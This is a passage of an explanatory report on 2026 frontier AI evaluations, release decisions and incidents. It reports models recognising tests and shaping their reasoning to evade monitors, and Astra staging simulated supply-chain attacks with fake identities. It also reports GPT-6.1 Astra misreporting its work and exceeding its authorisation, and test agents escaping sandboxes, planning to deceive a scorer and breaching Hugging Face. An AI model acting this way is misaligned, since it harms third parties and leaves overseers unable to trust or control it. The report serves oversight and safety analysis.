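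OpenAI took a precautionary approach to Astra while the model's cyber rating was still uncertain. Google's assessment of its newest model also left several thresholds unresolved, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, adds to the uncertainty. It was more common in Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

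### Why imperfect tests can still be useful

Defenders of testing can point out that flawed tests have already led companies to add safeguards. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Some had only the internet, while others could also use Claude without its usual protections. Those who used Claude Opus 4 wrote better plans with fewer important mistakes.

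The exercise left out the practical skill, materials and persistence that a real attempt would need. Anthropic nevertheless applied stricter protections to Opus 4, including automatic filters on requests and answers, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

The later laboratory trial included Opus 4 among its models and found no significant effect on completing the core tasks, so Anthropic may have acted earlier than it needed to. But filters take months to develop, and acting early gave Anthropic time to improve them before it released models that were better at biology. The researcher who wrote METR's account of the trial recommends that companies have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they need them.

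An imperfect test is therefore better evidence that safeguards are needed than that they are unnecessary, because weak elicitation can only understate a model's abilities. High scores can also mislead, as METR's 270-hour result and AISI's tests on undefended networks show, but that mistake usually leads to an unnecessary restriction.

Such restrictions hinder legitimate research. The filters on Fable 5.2, the broadly available version of Mythos 5.2, block most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, so many scientists must apply for special access or use a weaker model. If companies applied precautions like these whenever a test was inconclusive, they would have to restrict a great deal of useful work and would come under pressure to lower their standards.

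How much a company should rely on an imperfect test also depends on whether it can reverse the release. If it controls access to the model, it can tighten the filters when a later trial finds a larger effect, although this won't undo any harm already done. After publishing the weights, it can't add filters to the copies people already have. An inconclusive result that might justify a restricted release is therefore a much weaker basis for publishing the weights.

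## Tests of model behaviour, and models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, whereas capability tests measure what it can do when testers push it to do its best. A model that can break into a computer network, for instance, will not necessarily try to. In a behavioural test, a tester might give an agent a very difficult task, leave a forbidden shortcut open, and count how often the agent takes it.

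The count is useful only if the model would act the same way in real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls this a crucial assumption of all evaluation, and warns that it may not hold for advanced models that take into account that they are being tested. It cites an early case from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly recognised a test and decided against misbehaving.

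Volkswagen's diesels passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions. Engineers designed the software to do this, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

### How often models recognise a test

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from about 2% to 20.6% during an experimental reinforcement learning run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), also gives 20.6% for experimental models, but takes its starting figure of 1–2% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic built. That comparison can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models. At 20.6%, awareness was common enough to distort a test for behaviour that occurs in only a few percent of runs.

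Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. Intervening in this way gives better evidence of an effect than a correlation does, because scenarios that look like tests may also differ from others in how much incentive they give the model to misbehave.

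Testers usually detect that a model has recognised a test by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models with roughly 7 to 49 billion parameters, and found that all six distinguish between evaluation and deployment at some layers. Counts of written mentions may therefore understate how often models recognise tests. A model can represent this distinction internally without acting on it, though, so the internal signal alone doesn't invalidate a test.

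Awareness is much more common in newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and found that it mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo concluded that, given the high awareness and short testing time, Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

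OpenAI also ran a test that looks more like ordinary work, using 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each write a new ending. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Astra's stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unspoken awareness still could.

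### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. A behavioural test catches 80% of unsafe models, and safe models always pass. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe. The test catches 80 of them, and the other 20 pass along with the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model is unsafe after it passes is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 900} \approx 2.2\%.$$

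Now suppose that half of the 80 models the test would have caught recognise it and behave well. The test catches only 40, and 60 unsafe models pass:

$$\frac{60}{60 + 900} \approx 6.3\%.$$

A pass still lowers the risk, but nearly three times as much risk remains.

Repeating the test helps much less when some models recognise it. If none did, a second, independent test of the same quality would leave 4 unsafe models among the 904 that passed, or 0.4%. But the 40 models that recognise this kind of test will pass it every time. Even if repeated testing caught all the other unsafe models, 40 of the remaining 940 would be unsafe, or 4.3%. To get below 4.3%, the company needs a different kind of evidence.

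Nobody knows the real values. Astra's 50.6% can't simply replace the "half" in the example, because a model that mentions a test may still behave as it would have anyway. The calculation does show that a company needs to know how often its test misses unsafe models before it can say what a pass means.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading the chain of thought might reveal whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but models often don't write down what drives their behaviour. UK AISI looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability and found that every model it checked had attempted to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

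OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's. In its tests, a second model tried to infer what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When this monitor saw only the chain of thought, it generally did worse on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often omitted the relevant evidence. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only actions, but generally did worse on Astra when it saw both reasoning and actions.

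Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 can. OpenAI instructed the models to follow rules such as reasoning only in lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to conceal something, which would make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

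OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the company's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. An ability that appears on instruction may never appear in ordinary use. But the system card also reports some cases in which Astra attempted evasion merely because it knew about the monitor, which Sol did not do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so a monitor should still have a good chance of noticing misbehaviour that takes a lot of thought. But that protection is shrinking. OpenAI cites AISI evaluations suggesting that Astra may now be able to do tasks about ten times longer than before without any written reasoning.

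The decline also weakens OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so it may have flagged Astra less often partly because Astra wrote less about what it was doing. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Astra also did better in simulated office work, where OpenAI counted outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of those cases and Sol in 18.8%.

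OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning, and that Astra's new architecture didn't cause the greater control. Fortune (2026) reports that the architecture still alarmed several outside experts, because other companies might extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card's statement of this promise doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't tell when OpenAI reaches it.

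### The simulated attacks by Astra

Despite these problems, one behavioural test found a serious failure before Astra's release. AISI had seen models attack real software projects during hacking evaluations, so it simulated similar situations. Each simulation gave the model a difficult security challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and an internet connection that appeared to have been left on by accident. The simulations tested whether the model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

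Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no attack could reach a real system. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes five runs of each scenario, with up to 200 turns per run. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity and could read Astra's full chain of thought.

Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. OpenAI and Apollo found the reverse when they compared Astra with Sol.

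| Behaviour | Who ran the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries or bypasses an action that a safety monitor has refused | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted, off-limits service during a hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes a simulated supply-chain attack during a hacking task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

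OpenAI's test with the planted service is the closest to AISI's. In both, an agent is stuck on a hard hacking task and can attack something outside its assignment. Anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have concluded that Astra was much safer than Sol in this situation. One possible explanation is that OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra learned to avoid some forbidden targets but not others. OpenAI warned that a test with two planted services provides limited evidence about other tasks.

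The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. The system card reports that Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The first rate is 12% rather than 29.2%, possibly because AISI made its simulations more realistic after earlier tests. Clear instructions prevented most of the attacks and take little effort to write, but real users often write vague ones.

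Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated.

These results don't measure how often Astra would attack real software. AISI chose situations likely to provoke an attack, and it acknowledges that OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of the activity. AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nobody would be harmed, the results would be much weaker evidence about real use.

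A model's belief that it is being tested can be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines an incident in July in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during an AISI evaluation. The model had referred to them as "personas". A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks its victims are imaginary, so the belief can bias a result in either direction. A model that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested is dangerous in real use whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

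### Better tests and other kinds of evidence

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic workplaces to do this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four frontier models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. OpenAI's replayed tasks were realistic by one measure. When a judge had to pick the real conversation from a pair, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

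It is hard to keep a test realistic when an agent can explore its surroundings. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which the institute put an agent in an isolated test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The most convincing test would give the agent access to the real internet, but a failure could then harm people.

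Another option is to study the model's internals. If researchers can find the internal signal that separates tests from real use, they may be able to weaken it and see whether the model then behaves worse. The study of six open-weight models makes this plausible, but all six are probably far smaller than a model like Astra. Outside testers would also need what Apollo Research (2026) calls white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals as well as its answers. Reliably removing the model's awareness of being tested would make the test more representative, but it would not reveal dangers that the test's scenarios leave out.

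Monitoring a model in use avoids the need to imitate real tasks. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model uses tools. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions missed almost nothing, but OpenAI had built it to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. The production system sometimes failed to give a successful sabotage attempt the top priority that alerts OpenAI's security team. Monitoring is therefore a useful second line of defence, but it can't replace testing before release because it detects misbehaviour only after the model has begun to act. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends stronger safeguards after release, alongside readable reasoning and better access for outside testers.

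Testing earlier checkpoints could help if awareness of being tested grows during training, as the Apollo and OpenAI study suggests. An early checkpoint may misbehave openly in a test that the finished model would recognise. Astra's control over its reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, so the written reasoning of earlier checkpoints may be more informative. But an early checkpoint is a different and usually less capable model. If it misbehaves and the final version doesn't, training may have removed the bad behaviour or only taught the model when to avoid it. To tell which happened, assessors need to know what the developer rewarded during training. Apollo Research proposes that independent assessors examine this confidential material and publish only their conclusion.

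## The record of staged, restricted and withheld releases

Testing a model before release achieves little unless the company is willing to act on a bad result. Since April 2026, several developers have restricted, delayed or dropped a release because of what their tests found or because they doubted their safeguards. These decisions are better evidence of how companies behave than the wording of their frameworks, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the companies had released the models anyway.

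### Why companies release in stages

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019, when it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in stages over nine months and the largest that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

A limited release lets a company see how people use a model before its mistakes can affect millions of them. How much the company learns depends on how many users it starts with. If a failure affects one user in 10,000, the chance that at least one of the first $n$ users runs into it is

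$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n,$$

which is about 10% for 1,000 users and 63% for 10,000. It also matters who these users are. Trusted partners rarely attack the safeguards, so a trouble-free trial with them is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop criminals.

Staged release can also give defenders a head start. If the people who fix software get a model that finds flaws in it first, they can fix some of those flaws before attackers have a similar tool. This works less well against biological weapons, because vaccines take much longer to prepare than software updates.

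A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not once it has published the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

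On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. It explained the decision by claiming that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the software industry needed time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium for defensive work. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the consortium included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

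A company may gain publicity by calling its model too dangerous to release, so outside checks are important. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. UK AISI's tests also showed a clear improvement over earlier models.

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company first had models of this class in February and made them generally available only in June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He thought that by restricting them, the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

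The sacrifice was somewhat less than the full four months, since any model needs some preparation between training and launch. But it was probably real, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up by the end of April. The benefit is harder to estimate. It depends on how many of the vulnerabilities developers fixed, and how many users installed the fixes, before attackers could find the same flaws.

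### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

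Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this happened because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic answered that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

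Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

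If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension prevented little harm. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although the government's decision to lift the controls gives the conclusion some support. The episode also shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Anthropic acted under a legal order, so the episode isn't evidence of voluntary restraint.

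The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started to draft one. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, which might have justified a fix without a shutdown.

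### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic still sells one model in two versions. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those limits for defenders and researchers.

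This arrangement lets most customers use the model's other abilities without waiting for Anthropic to decide that the hacking skills are safe for everyone. But the public version still has those skills, so the restriction depends entirely on the safeguards. A universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would give an attacker something close to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, but it thinks making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

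Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small bypass would usually let through only those requests and not the dangerous ones.

Legitimate users can work around such a restriction if they know about it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hiding a restriction may make it harder to evade, but it can also mislead people trying to measure what the model can do.

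### GPT-6 Astra in 27 days

OpenAI documented its decisions about Astra well enough to reconstruct them by date.

| Date in 2026 | Days since first warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 0 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | 11 | Announced a slower pace of development and a revision of its framework |
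| 1 September | 25 | Confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | 27 | Began the release with a limited set of organisations |

Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that these first organisations were in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get access within days. OpenAI first offered the strongest hacking functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

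Between the warning and the release, OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards and tested them. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It also uses filters, monitoring and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

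Astra is a fairly good example of a framework influencing a release. OpenAI tightened its controls when it first suspected that the model was Critical, 25 days before it confirmed this, and says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Any delay was shorter than the 27 days from warning to launch, because some of that time would have passed anyway.

The confirmation came only two days before the release began. OpenAI had already been working on the safeguards for weeks, so it didn't make the whole decision in two days. But people outside the company had almost no time to dispute its reasoning.

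### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of how the model behaved. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

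The model had become less likely to give up when a task was difficult. An agent that keeps trying may also be more likely to try things it shouldn't, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, described this trade-off. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, so OpenAI may still release some version of the model.

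This is the clearest case of behavioural tests stopping a release. OpenAI gave up a planned product the day before its annual developer conference, where a launch would have had a large audience. But Jain's quoted statements don't specify what test results would have allowed a release. GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated attacks on software projects in AISI's tests, and OpenAI still considered it fit for release. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI judged the two models consistently.

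OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since an agent that gives customers false reports about its work is a bad product. Shelving it therefore resembles the chemical companies' work on accidents more than their work on pollution. Withholding Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of restraint for the sake of others, because most victims of its misuse would have been strangers to the company.

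### Decisions by other companies and in November

OpenAI has also retired a model without releasing it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. At the same time, he suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Google first released Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access at the end of September. But by 18 November it had rolled out four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

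Developers of open-weight models can also release in stages, as Z.ai did with its new model GLM-5.3. On 14 August, Z.ai warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in the meantime, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. It cannot withdraw them, so it can no longer control any danger the partners missed.

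In the latest case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the delays "costly". The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors would have welcomed new products. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the pause covers only some frontier models and will last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard.

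These decisions don't fit the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each company always chooses speed over safety. In August, OpenAI slowed down days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In November, Anthropic held back models while Google was releasing its own. But these delays lasted weeks or a few months, and a company that accepts a short delay may still refuse one that would make it lose the lead permanently.

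In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful conduct spreads through a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says this makes those companies more interested in the same practices. Restricted access has spread, and Anthropic and OpenAI now both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. But OpenAI could also have adopted the practice because it faced the same danger, and it had released GPT-2 in stages two years before Anthropic existed.

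In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, and that staying there pushes its rivals to build powerful models faster. If he is right, the benefit of each careful release has to outweigh the effect of that extra speed. Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

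### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction keeps an ability from attackers only until they can get it elsewhere. Open-weight models are the most important alternative because, as CAISI notes, people who run these models themselves can get around the safeguards.

UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On another part of AISI's tests, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag on hacking is therefore between four and seven months. The lag in general AI abilities is probably about four months.

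The time that Anthropic bought by restricting Mythos Preview can also be estimated directly.

| Event | Days after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated corporate attack in 2 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview | 23 |
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, with open weights | 67 |
| Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 143 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded from the GPT-5.5 result that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Twenty-three days is the right figure for Anthropic's commercial lead, but it probably understates the defenders' head start, because attackers would first have to get around OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI can filter requests to GPT-5.5 and ban people who misuse it.

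How much of a head start the restriction on Mythos gave depends on the task. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities, which would mean a head start of just over two months. But an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview's major advance was in that step. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploits. By that measure, the head start was almost five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may have reasons to stress how close the Chinese model is, so the real figure could be somewhat higher.

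Theft could end a head start at any time. Suppose a restriction would otherwise last five months, and thieves have a constant 5% chance per month of stealing the weights. With $L$ for the length in months and $h$ for the monthly rate of theft, the average head start is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-hL}}{h} = \frac{1 - e^{-0.25}}{0.05} \approx 4.4 \text{ months}.$$

The average falls only a little, but there is a 22% chance that the thieves succeed within the five months. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real rate. According to Business Today, Anthropic has moved its most sensitive weights to restricted computers and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That should make theft harder, though judging by the number of fixes, the systems had many weaknesses.

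Whether five months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can update their systems. A browser maker can send a fix to most users within weeks, while a hospital or power plant may run the same equipment for years without an update. Longer restrictions would give such organisations more time, but only until another developer publishes a similar model.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai have all held back models though no law required it. This is good evidence against the most cynical view of the frameworks, that test results never affect a release, but much weaker evidence that companies hold back every model they should.

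The public usually learns of a delay only if the company announces it. If a company ignores a worrying result and releases a model on schedule, the release may look normal. If a company should delay ten models but delays only three, outsiders will see three examples of caution and may never learn about the other seven. They therefore can't tell from the number of delays how often companies make the right decision.

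Companies may also call a delay a safety measure when they have several reasons for it, such as an unreliable product, a shortage of computing power, or a wish to appear responsible before a stock market listing. A decision is more convincing as a safety measure when it clearly costs the company money. According to Constantin, Amodei told his critics that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. If so, those safeguards lose Anthropic business, but the claim comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits from it.

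Even a costly delay doesn't show how much harm it prevented. Attackers might have used Mythos Preview to do great damage in April, or they might have lacked the skill or interest. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many vulnerabilities partners fixed during a restriction, and how many attempts at misuse they blocked after lifting it. They could also state in advance the conditions for ending a restriction. As Business Today describes it, Anthropic's latest pause will end when Anthropic decides that its defences against misuse have reached "a higher standard".

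## Incidents during training and testing

Release decisions only cover models that a company intends to release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

OpenAI's 26 August technical report on the incident gives the sequence of events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July.

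### Warnings in May and June

The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, computer environments cut off from the internet and from each other. But they needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server they all shared.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying, and eventually attacked the package server to try to get online. The attack failed. Four days later, another agent in a similar position left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began writing their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

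Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received the reward. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the July prototype, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

In late June, agents in a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

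The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

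### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a specified vulnerability and asks for a working attack. To prove the attack works, the agent has to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI ran the evaluation on GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It ran them without the filters that block hacking requests from customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

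Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without attacking anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could simply have submitted the flags. One agent assigned work to hundreds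 of others, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

That search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they looked for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and shared them on the board. The next day, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to extract more credentials and then run their own code on its servers.

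About 700 agents took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Agents joined even though METR found that they recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious. By the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

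### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face contained the attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

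On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert because agents were taking over parts of the company's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. The following day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

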